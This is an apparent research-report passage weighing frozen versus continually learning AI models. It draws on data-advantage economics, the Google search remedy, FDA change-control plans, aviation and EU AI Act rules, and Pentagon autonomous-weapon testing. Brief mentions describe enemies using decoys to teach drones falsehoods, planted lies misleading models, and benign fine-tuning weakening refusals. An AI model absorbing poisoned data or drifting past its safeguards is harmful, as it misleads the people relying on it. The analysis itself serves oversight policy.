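The contract terms probably limit continual learning more than pinning does. Much of what Patel's video editor learns at work is information a company wouldn't want a shared model to learn, since competitors use that model too. A business can still have a model trained for it alone, with an adapter or a private fine-tune. But a shared model that learns from use would have to get its data mainly from consumers and from businesses willing to opt in.

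## Economic studies of whether user data gives a lasting lead

Contracts already keep many business customers' data out of training. If a company also stopped training on other users' data, its product would get somewhat worse, but economic research suggests that rivals would gain less than the idea of a data flywheel implies. Studies, mostly of search engines and online shops, find that additional user data improves a product less and less, and that small improvements win few customers. However, a US court considered Google's data a bigger advantage than this research would suggest, and ordered the company to share some of it.

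### When learning from customers protects a leader

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models two kinds of data flywheel. In across-user learning, a company pools what it learns from all its customers. If people looking for a repair manual keep choosing the third result, a search engine can move that result to the top for everyone. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the person who supplied the data, as when an assistant learns how one user likes reports laid out.

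Across-user learning helps a leader win new customers, because they benefit immediately from other users' data. Within-user learning mainly helps it keep existing customers, since anyone who leaves has to teach a rival's product from scratch. Freezing the weights wouldn't remove the advantage from within-user learning, because an assistant can store information about a user in notes.

A simplified version of the across-user case shows why the learning curve matters. Let s be a product's quality without any user data, n the amount of data its maker has learned from, and f(n) the improvement those data bring. If the leader (L) and the challenger (C) charge the same price, a new customer prefers the leader when

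s_L + f(n_L) > s_C + f(n_C)

Suppose the leader has learned from 10 million users and the challenger from 1 million. If the learning curve flattens after half a million users, the two learning terms are equal and the challenger can win with a slightly better design. If the curve is still rising at 10 million, the challenger's design has to be better by enough to offset the leader's extra learning.

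In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm's advantage also depends on whether it learns more efficiently than its rival and on what customers expect. Expectations matter because the product improves while people use it. A subscriber may stay with the leader, even if the challenger is better today, because she expects the leader to be better next year. The challenger can respond by charging less, giving up some revenue from early customers to get their data.

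Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that customer data usually doesn't shut out competitors, though managers and investors often assume it eventually will. In a policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, they add that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones. A messaging service becomes more useful to you with every friend who joins, but a company may learn almost nothing from its ten-millionth customer's data. A theoretical model can't show how much a real product improves with more data, so the argument depends on measurements.

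### Four times the data for half the error

When a company estimates an average from independent examples, its typical error falls with the square root of the number of examples:

E(n) = k / √n

where k depends on how much the examples vary. The table starts from an invented error of 8%.

| Examples | Error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 40,000 | 4% |
| 160,000 | 2% |
| 640,000 | 1% |

Four times the data halves the error, so halving it twice takes sixteen times the data. Starting from 10,000 examples, the first halving takes 30,000 more and the second another 120,000. A leader with four times as much data as its rival always has half the rival's error, but the gap narrows as both collect more data. The gap is four percentage points when the rival has 10,000 examples and one point when the rival has 160,000.

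Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested this pattern on Amazon's forecasts of demand for its products. Amazon can gain data by selling more products in a category or by selling the same product for longer. Theory predicts that forecast errors will shrink in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Forecasts did improve as a product's own history grew, with diminishing returns. Adding products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions.

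Bajari and colleagues controlled for both kinds of data and found that Amazon's forecasts still improved over the years, which suggests that new models and technology helped. A competitor with less data could copy those advances or develop its own.

The flat result for extra products suggests that not all user data is worth pooling. A model may learn more about an insurer's work from that insurer's own claims than from the records of a thousand other companies. But the comparison with language models is loose, since they work well largely because training on one kind of text helps with others.

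### What search engines gain from more searches

Search is the closest well-studied case, because search engines can learn from people's clicks which results were useful. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when companies changed how long they kept their search logs. Yahoo, for example, cut the period from 13 months to 3 and later raised it to 18, according to Slashdot's *Google, Bing, Yahoo Data Retention Doesn't Improve Search Quality, Study Claims*. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that these changes affected the flow of visitors from search engines to other websites, as they should have if losing old logs made the results worse.

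This result applies only to old data. A large search engine that keeps three months of logs still has an enormous number of searches to learn from, and its ranking models may still reflect the logs it deleted. The finding could be evidence against freezing weights, because if three recent months of logs work as well as thirteen, most of the value may be in recent data. Tucker had received funding from Google for other research, though Chiou and Tucker state that nobody funded this study.

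Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, measured the learning curve more directly. They used Microsoft's internal logs to track how the click-through rate (the share of searches in which someone clicks a result) changed for queries new to Bing as more people made the same search. Because click-through rates tend to drift down for other reasons, they counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different result at the top.

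They estimate that going from 1 search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points, and they report that Schaefer and Sapi's 2023 study found 3 to 5 points over the same range. That range is just over 12 doublings, so each doubling adds about half a point, and Bing needs only one more search for the first half-point but 2,500 more for the last.

This curve favors a leader more than the square-root rule does, because a leader with four times as much data stays two doublings ahead however large both companies become. Even so, the gap in quality is small. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had all of Google's data.

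They also tested whether people would notice, in an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered $10 for using Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again.

The researchers' browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people paid to use the search engine. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. In a sample of this size, a fall that small could be due to chance, but the true fall could also have been as large as nine points.

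Allcott and colleagues simulated what would happen if Google had to share its click and query data with Bing, and Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. By contrast, removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

Allcott and colleagues describe the data-sharing simulation as speculative. They estimated the learning curve from new queries on one search engine, and two weeks may be too short for people to react to a small difference in quality. Business buyers of AI models may also respond more strongly to such a difference than users of a free search engine, since many test models on their own tasks before choosing one. In Menlo Ventures' survey, though, only 11% of companies had switched suppliers in a year.

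### The Google search case

A judge on the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) treats the resulting data as one of the benefits of breaking the law. Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of its main ranking models uses 13 months of clicks and queries, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

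The opinion emphasizes rare queries. Of 3.7 million different phrases entered in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Diminishing returns apply to each query separately, so the millionth search for "weather" barely improves a search engine's results, but the third search for an obscure machine part may improve them a lot. A market leader can therefore keep improving on rare queries long after more data has stopped helping much with common ones.

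Allcott and colleagues accounted for rare queries and still found a small average gain. The court accepted that sharing data might do little for Bing on desktop computers, but pointed out that the study didn't cover mobile devices, where Bing handles 1.3% of queries and Google 94.9%. The court expected smaller search engines to gain more. That is consistent with the study's curve, since a company with very little data can double it many times by adding relatively small amounts.

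Google argued that sharing would let rivals rely on its work and give everyone less reason to innovate. Hagiu and Wright similarly worry that compulsory sharing may hurt customers. The judge thought Google exaggerated the problem, partly because competition in AI would force it to keep investing, but he still narrowed the order.

The court's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) requires Google to sell qualified competitors two sets of data at marginal cost. One describes the pages in its index, including when Google last visited each page and how likely it is to be spam. The other is the user data behind two of Google's models, GLUE and RankEmbed, which it must provide at least twice. Competitors may use the data in a search engine or a generative AI product. Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models, so competitors would have to train their own systems on the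 data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute fears that the judge narrowed the original proposals so much that they may not work.

The order hasn't yet tested whether shared data helps rivals. It took effect on 3 February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported in May that Google hadn't yet had to share any data, because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualifying companies weren't settled. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the ruling, or at least to keep AI companies from getting the data. The Justice Department and most of the states that sued have also appealed, seeking tougher measures, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*.

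In November, the committee overseeing the order advised the judge that generative AI companies could receive Google's search results without being able to use them for grounding, which means basing an AI's answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

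The European Union has made a similar demand. In July 2026 the European Commission specified which query, click and ranking data Google must share, and included AI services that offer search, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google has appealed against that as well.

### Whether the results apply to language models

A search engine learns from users which existing pages to show, whereas a language model learns most of how to write answers from other people's text and simulated practice before any customer uses it. In the earlier formula, s is therefore probably large compared with f(n). Google makes a similar point in its appeal, saying that AI companies are succeeding wildly without its search data. Google has an interest in saying so, and those companies have their own users' data, but they did build popular products without the world's largest collection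 of search clicks.

The court found that language models had reduced search engines' need for user data but had not replaced that data. An OpenAI witness testified that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on uncommon queries. A model most needs a good search engine for these queries, and it can use one even if its weights are frozen.

A rival can also copy some of what a leader has learned from users without seeing any of their data. In a method called distillation, the rival sends the leader's model a large set of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The small model in the web-application experiment improved greatly this way, but its tasks were narrow, and a company can try to block customers who copy its model. Copying also misses anything the rival doesn't think to ask about, so a lesson about a rare fault is harder to copy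 than a generally better way of writing code.

Open models also give newcomers a head start. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 even though it had been updating Composer 1.5 from live use. Cursor could abandon the weights it had updated from user interactions because better training more than made up for the loss, although it kept its records and its experience of what programmers want.

The length of a leader's advantage depends on how fast the rival improves by other means:

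lead in months = d / g

where d is the quality that user data adds and g is the rival's monthly improvement from everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that user data makes a model 3% better and ordinary training makes the rival's model 2% better each month. The rival then reaches the leader's present quality in six weeks. By that time the leader has improved too, so the rival may stay six weeks behind indefinitely. The lead widens only if the leader's growing share of users brings ever larger gains, and neither the Amazon study nor the search studies found a curve that steep.

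We can roughly estimate how long the lead from user data lasts without knowing d and g. OpenAI and Anthropic replaced models in the same line every two to three months in 2026. If a new version usually brings a larger improvement than user data does, which seems likely for general abilities, the lead lasts less than one release cycle.

The lead could be much longer where a model learns from use that nobody else can observe. Public text contains plenty of finished code but few records of an experienced engineer correcting an agent over several weeks. A competitor could pay people to record such work, much as GitHub recorded its volunteers' edits. But long, specialised projects would be more expensive to record, and many customers who run them have contracts that forbid training on their data.

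### Delaying user data or giving it up

A company that follows only the release rule still learns from its users, just later. The search figures allow a rough comparison between this delay and giving up user data altogether. Suppose 5,000 people have made a particular search over two years, and each doubling of that number adds half a percentage point to the click-through rate.

| Policy | Searches the model has learned from | Click-through rate lost |
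|---|---|---|
| Learns immediately | 5,000 | none |
| Six-month delay, steady use | 3,750 | about 0.2 points |
| Six-month delay, total searches doubling every six months | 2,500 | about 0.5 points |
| Never learns from later searches | 1 | 6.1 points |

On these assumptions, a six-month delay loses the company 3% to 8% of what it would lose by never learning from users. The loss from delay is larger under the square-root rule. A company with 3,750 examples has an error about 15% higher than one with 5,000, and a company with 2,500 has an error 41% higher.

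Both calculations measure how much data the company has, but not how recent it is. In the court's example, people who search for "us open" want golf in June and tennis in September, so results based on six-month-old clicks would show them the wrong sport. A language model can look up which tournament is on this week, but that won't give it a skill that its rivals have only just begun to learn from their users.

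For a general-purpose model, a company that never trained on deployment data would probably fall behind by weeks or a few months, and by more in specialised agent work. A company that used the data but waited for the next tested release would usually fall behind by a small part of that, provided its releases were no more than a few months apart. The estimate for general-purpose models is based on studies of other products and a few figures from coding assistants. To measure the lag directly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without user data, then see how many months of ordinary progress the version without it needed to catch up.

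## Medical and aviation rules that already require fixed models

Companies that sell medical AI in the United States already follow a strict form of the release rule. They need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI-enabled devices, and they normally have to apply again if they retrain one in a way that significantly affects its performance. These requirements haven't kept companies out of the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, 977 of them since January 2023.

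### Locked and adaptive devices

In 2019, FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* placed medical software on a spectrum from locked to adaptive. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it gets the same input, and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one result in January and another in June. The AI devices FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

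"Locked" is stricter than "frozen" in one respect, because a locked device must give the same output whenever it gets the same input. A chatbot with frozen weights can answer the same question differently if it picks its words partly at random or reads notes from earlier sessions. The maker of a locked device can still retrain it, test the result and replace the old version, so a locked device is closer to a versioned release than to a permanently fixed model.

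The difficulty for makers was that each new version could require a review. Under the rules FDA described in 2019, a maker had to apply again if an update significantly affected the device's performance or safety, altered its intended use, or introduced a major change to the algorithm. The agency expected much retraining on new data to need a review.

Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which demands the most evidence. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median review for devices authorised in 2024 took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through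 De Novo.

By the staleness formula, if a maker retrains a device once a year on data that are four months old at release, the device's data are roughly ten months old on average. A five-month review before each release raises that average to 15 months. If a device learned every day, reviewing each update separately would be impossible.

The FDA acknowledged that its traditional approach to regulating medical devices was not designed for adaptive software. It proposed that manufacturers describe planned changes in their first application, so the agency could approve the plan along with the device.

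### What a change control plan contains

FDA warned in 2019 that it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole proposal. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve predetermined change control plans. The agency published draft guidance on AI devices in 2023, a final version in December 2024, and another in August 2025. The 2025 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things.

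- **A description of the changes.** The maker lists what it intends to change. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also has to say whether the changes will happen automatically or by hand, whether every copy of the device will get them or only some, and how often they will come.
- **A protocol.** This explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and what results a new version must achieve.
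- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The 2019 paper described the first part as a "region of potential changes" around the original device. This resembles the region of permitted weights that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate, but FDA's region is a set of kinds of change, defined in words. If a change stays inside the region, the maker records it and doesn't have to apply again. Under the 2019 proposal, makers would also report to FDA periodically on their updates and how the device performed in use.

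Changes made under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. In one of FDA's examples, the maker of software that uses photographs to manage the healing of scars couldn't rely on a plan approved for that purpose to start diagnosing melanoma, because a mistake about cancer could do far more harm. Healthcare Dive also reports that FDA has authorised plans through all three routes.

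The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the National Law Review equates with continuous learning. American rules therefore allow medical devices to learn in use if the maker sets limits on the learning and persuades FDA that its tests will catch a bad update. Under a frozen-weight norm, a regulator could likewise approve a company's testing procedure once, and the company would apply it to every release.

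### One device and its first update

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors find it hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases and sometimes have to remove a piece of lung to be sure. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan.

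Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines the two networks' results. If the breathing measurement is missing, it uses version 1.

The plan set two kinds of test. Version 2 had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). It also had to show that it was not much worse than version 1. For sensitivity, this meant

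lower limit of (S₂ − S₁) > −10 percentage points

where S₁ and S₂ are the two versions' sensitivities and the lower limit allows for chance in the sample. Specificity had to pass the same test.

Researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The table converts their percentages into numbers of patients. The thin-slice scans are the detailed kind Fibresolve is intended for.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
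|---|---|---|
| With the disease, correctly identified (all scans) | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Without the disease, correctly cleared (all scans) | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |
| With the disease, correctly identified (thin-slice) | 22 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Without the disease, correctly cleared (thin-slice) | 80 of 97 | 82 of 97 |

Across all scans, sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The improvement could easily be due to chance, but version 2 passed the test because the lower end of that interval is well above −10. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions identified only 11.8% of those who had the disease.

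A ten-point margin is generous. With the same uncertainty, a version four points worse than version 1 would probably have passed this test, though it might have missed the separate target for sensitivity. If makers compared each version only with the one before, three such updates could lower the score by 12 points without any of them failing. As Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe it, the framework avoids this by comparing updates with the version that FDA originally authorised.

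The study that supported version 1's authorisation used the same 300 patients. If IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, keeps testing new versions on them, it may choose designs that happen to suit those patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, so an outside test on new patients would be more convincing.

This comparison is useful but limited evidence of what medicine loses by keeping devices fixed. It suggests that a hospital would lose very little by staying on version 1 instead of moving to version 2. However, both networks trained on the same group of patients, so the gain came from a different design and extra inputs, not from anything the device learned in hospitals. The test patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't be used to tell whether version 1 has become less accurate on today's scanners. Measuring that would require running a fixed device and a regularly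 retrained one side by side on new patients for several years.

### How many devices have plans

Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for all 168 AI devices it authorised in 2024 and found change control plans in 28 (16.7%). Plans were less common in radiology (15 of 125 devices, or 12%) than in other specialties (13 of 43, or 30%).

Five out of six makers did not obtain the right to update their devices without another review, although a public summary might leave out a plan that exists. Many makers may have seen little need to change a working product. Almarie and colleagues also suggest that makers were unsure how to meet the agency's expectations. Timing must also have mattered, since the Federal Register (2024) notice of the final guidance is dated 4 December, after companies had prepared nearly all of that year's applications. The share of makers with this right will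 probably rise.

The number of devices that learn in use is much less certain, because Almarie and colleagues didn't record it and no published total seems to exist. Fibresolve has a change control plan but doesn't learn from use, so a plan alone doesn't show that a device does. But a device that often changed its own performance would hardly be practical without a plan, so 28 is probably close to an upper limit for the devices authorised in 2024, and the real number could be zero.

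### Aircraft systems

The first machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered only "nonadaptive supervised learning", according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. Such systems are trained on examples with known answers and do not change afterwards. The guidance therefore gave companies no way to win approval for a system that learned in flight.

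In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in examples without known answers. The agency left reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes chatbots, for later. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

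EASA (2026) went further in June with a draft of its third concept paper, which is technical guidance, not binding rules. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. A developer can train a system with reinforcement learning in a simulator and fix its weights before anyone flies with it, so including the method doesn't mean accepting learning in operation.

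A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September gives the best idea of the agency's present approach. EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared set of conditions, and for configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in service and managing every change to it. Once the system is in use, someone has to monitor it for falling performance and for data drift, which occurs when the inputs stop resembling the training data.

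All of this suits a fixed model that engineers monitor and occasionally replace. But the paper doesn't mention learning during operation, so it neither bans the practice nor explains how a company could get it approved. Aviation is weaker evidence than medicine because EASA's specifications are still a proposal and there is no record of AI sold under them comparable to the FDA's list of more than 1,600 authorisations.

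### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

EASA describes its proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 in that section, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, expressly allows for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

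Suppose doctors order a biopsy only for patients whom scan-reading software flags, and the software flags 37 of the 83 who have a disease. The hospital records the other 46 as healthy. If the software then trains on those records, it learns that scans like theirs are normal, and it will miss more patients of the same kind. Its measured accuracy might even rise, because the patients it misses are recorded as healthy. A developer could break this feedback loop by arranging biopsies or follow-up for a random sample of unflagged patients.

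The exemption Schnurr describes for changes planned in advance comes from Article 43. At the first conformity assessment, the provider of a system that continues to learn must use its technical documentation to describe the planned changes and explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes.

This closely resembles FDA's change control plan. The main difference is that FDA reviews each plan before the device goes on sale, whereas Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring. Schnurr's concern that a vague plan could permit almost any update is more serious for those uses, because no outside reviewer has to approve the plan first. A market surveillance authority could still object after the software was on sale.

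These duties have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use, so nobody has had to comply with them yet. They show what European lawmakers are prepared to allow, but not how companies will respond. They are separate from the computing thresholds for modified general-purpose models.

### Why device makers comply

The history of medical AI is good evidence that companies will sell fixed models, and invest in new ones, when they can't reach customers any other way. The FDA authorised about 135 AI devices a year between 2020 and 2022, and about 279 a year from January 2023 to June 2026.

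We can't tell from this growth which products the rules prevented, because an adaptive device that a company gave up on when it couldn't see how to win approval isn't on FDA's list. The figures also aren't evidence that companies would keep their models fixed voluntarily. A maker of scan-reading software doesn't lose American customers to a rival whose device learns every night, because the rival needs FDA's permission too. A chatbot company that froze its weights while others updated theirs wouldn't have that protection.

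Medical devices also have narrow uses. Fibresolve answers one question about one kind of scan, and lungs don't change from year to year, so its users may lose little if the weights stay the same for two years. A coding agent does thousands of different tasks with software that changes every month. If device makers readily accept a rule that makes them lose little, we can infer less from that about companies that would lose more.

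The FDA's authority also depends on what a product is for. Software that handles a hospital's paperwork or encourages healthy habits isn't a medical device under American law, and neither are some tools that give doctors limited help with decisions. A company could therefore sell a language model for hospital paperwork and update it every night, but need the FDA's permission to sell the same model for diagnosis. General-purpose models have so many uses that a frozen-weight norm written like medical law would not cover most of them. To cover them, the norm would have to apply to the model itself, whatever the seller says it is for.

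## Armed forces: testing rules and pressure to retrain

Device makers can tolerate the FDA's rules partly because their rivals must follow them too. Armed forces have a stronger reason to change their models quickly, because an enemy can update its drones without anyone's approval. But an untested model also poses a greater risk to them. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is meant to address both problems by requiring new tests after a change and software that engineers can reprogram quickly.

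### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must pass realistic trials against an opponent who takes countermeasures. After the initial trials, "any further changes to the system" need appropriate testing to check that critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools such as simulations where possible.

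Some changes need more testing. Suppose a drone can search, track, attack or return to base. If an update lets it also wait on the ground for a target, testers have to study its behaviour in that new state. If an update lets it go straight from searching to attacking, the department's director of operational testing may order new trials of the whole weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, gives machine learning as an example of something that could alter a weapon's operating state and so require new tests. The directive's own clause on changes doesn't mention machine learning. Retraining a drone to recognise another kind of tank needn't create a new operating state, but it still changes the system, so the general requirement should apply. The directive doesn't specify how much testing is "appropriate".

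Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision are exempt from these approvals but still need testing. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing.

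The same section on testing requires evidence that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data. Before approving a weapon for use, the senior officials must also check that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive is therefore a version of the release rule that assumes frequent releases.

The directive may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to it within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) still described the update as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No revision seems to have been published since then, so the 2023 text is probably still the latest public version.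 The department could have changed its rules without publishing them, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

The directive also doesn't apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon system, which leaves out a lot of military AI. CSIS wants the department to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise an army could carefully retest a missile after each update but follow looser rules when it updates the software that picks the missile's targets.

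### Retraining at a base and learning aboard a weapon

Retraining at a base works much like the periodic releases of commercial models. Drones record video, people label it, engineers train a new version, and testers check that version before a technician loads it for the next flight. The weights stay fixed in the air. If a weapon learned during a mission, nobody could test its updated weights before it fired.

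Learning on board a drone also has practical problems. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank and destroys it gets no correction unless somebody inspects the wreck. A drone that explodes on its target loses whatever it learned unless it has already transmitted its new weights, which enemy jamming may prevent. The enemy can also try to use decoys to teach a drone falsehoods, much as planted lies misled the models in Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiment.

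The directive doesn't explicitly ban learning aboard a weapon. A manufacturer could argue that later updates aren't changes to the system because the testers approved the learning procedure along with the weapon, as the FDA approves a change control plan along with a medical device. That argument would probably fail under the Congressional Research Service's reading of the directive.

The American documents provide for retraining followed by testing, and none describes a weapon that learns in flight. But they are rules and plans, so they don't show how often units retrain a weapon's model or how well anyone tests it afterwards.

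A survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, provides a little evidence on how closely people follow such guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the survey in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

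The survey suggests that some weapons could go into service without a settled plan for noticing when a fixed model had become outdated or an update had made it worse. But it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those were at an early stage. It also doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because the principles come from a memo and aren't binding.

### Pressure to move faster

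The department issued a memo in January 2026 saying it would become an "AI-first" force, KJZZ reports. The White House memorandum of June goes further on commercial models, calling for the most advanced ones to be available to national security staff "without delay". It gave the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff have models as good as those the public can use. It doesn't set a maximum number of days between a model's public release and its arrival in the armed forces.

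The armed forces can field new models quickly and still keep weights frozen, since each model can arrive as a fixed version. Fielding models quickly does conflict with the time needed to test them. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most capable public model for 75 days. If the armed forces had spent 60 days testing it, their staff would have had it for only 15 days before its successor came out. If every release followed that schedule, they would be a version behind 80% of the time.

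Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has also tried to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo he signed on 28 September, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk".

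This last rule makes sense when two services are buying the same interceptor, but it would work badly for retrained weights, because someone would have to decide whether the change was material before the review that might reveal the danger. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, training on harmless maths problems weakened a model's refusals, and such training would probably have looked immaterial. The memo doesn't mention retraining, so we don't know how officials would treat it.

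### What the example of Ukraine shows

American officials often justify this hurry by pointing to Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that when Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September, he said the lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

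Hegseth was talking about how the armed forces organise themselves and buy equipment. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project meant to lead to the new command, also want a system "built to adapt at scale", but their October letter, as described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, is about choosing and paying for weapons. A drone unit can adapt without changing any model's weights, by fitting a different radio, flying a different route or switching suppliers. The remarks are good evidence that the officials fear falling behind, but they don't show whether Ukrainian engineers retrain drone software on battlefield video, or how long a new version takes to reach the front.

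West and Strasiser also want the department to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on their results in competitions, exercises and combat. This is selection among systems, as Hendrycks describes it, and it will favour models that hit their targets. The results may not reflect restraint towards civilians unless someone measures it separately.

### How much a week of testing costs

The earlier staleness formula, L + T/2, gives a rough idea of what testing costs against an enemy who adapts. Here L is the number of weeks that training and testing take, and T is the number of weeks between versions. Suppose each week of age costs a model c percentage points of accuracy because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. The average loss is then

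c × (L + T/2)

In an invented example, a model would find 90% of enemy vehicles if its data were perfectly fresh, but it loses five percentage points for each week the data ages. Training takes one week.

| New version every | Testing time | Average age of data | Vehicles found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1 week | 8 weeks | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks | 70% |
| 4 weeks | 1 day | 3.1 weeks | 74% |
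| 2 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 75% |
| 1 week | 1 day | 1.6 weeks | 82% |

An army that releases an updated model every month after a week of testing would gain slightly more by releasing twice as often than by cutting testing to a day. So it can respond to a fast-moving enemy for some time without giving up its tests. But a release every 12 weeks, roughly the pace of commercial laboratories, would be far too slow in this war. If the enemy's changes reduced the share of vehicles found by only half a percentage point a week, a model updated every 12 weeks would still find 86% of them, and the army would have little reason to release faster.

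A week may be enough for a narrow test. By the earlier formula for rare failures, a tester needs about 3,000 engagements without a mistake to be 95% confident that a drone attacks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000. A simulator could run that many in a week. But the result would be reliable only to the extent that the simulation matched the real battlefield, and an enemy's newly changed tactics are the hardest part to simulate.

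### Why a state might accept fixed weights

Reliability is the most obvious reason to keep a deployed model fixed. In a guidebook on testing AI systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalize from particular tests. Some models also react strongly to small changes in their input. The department's recommendations include involving testers early in development.

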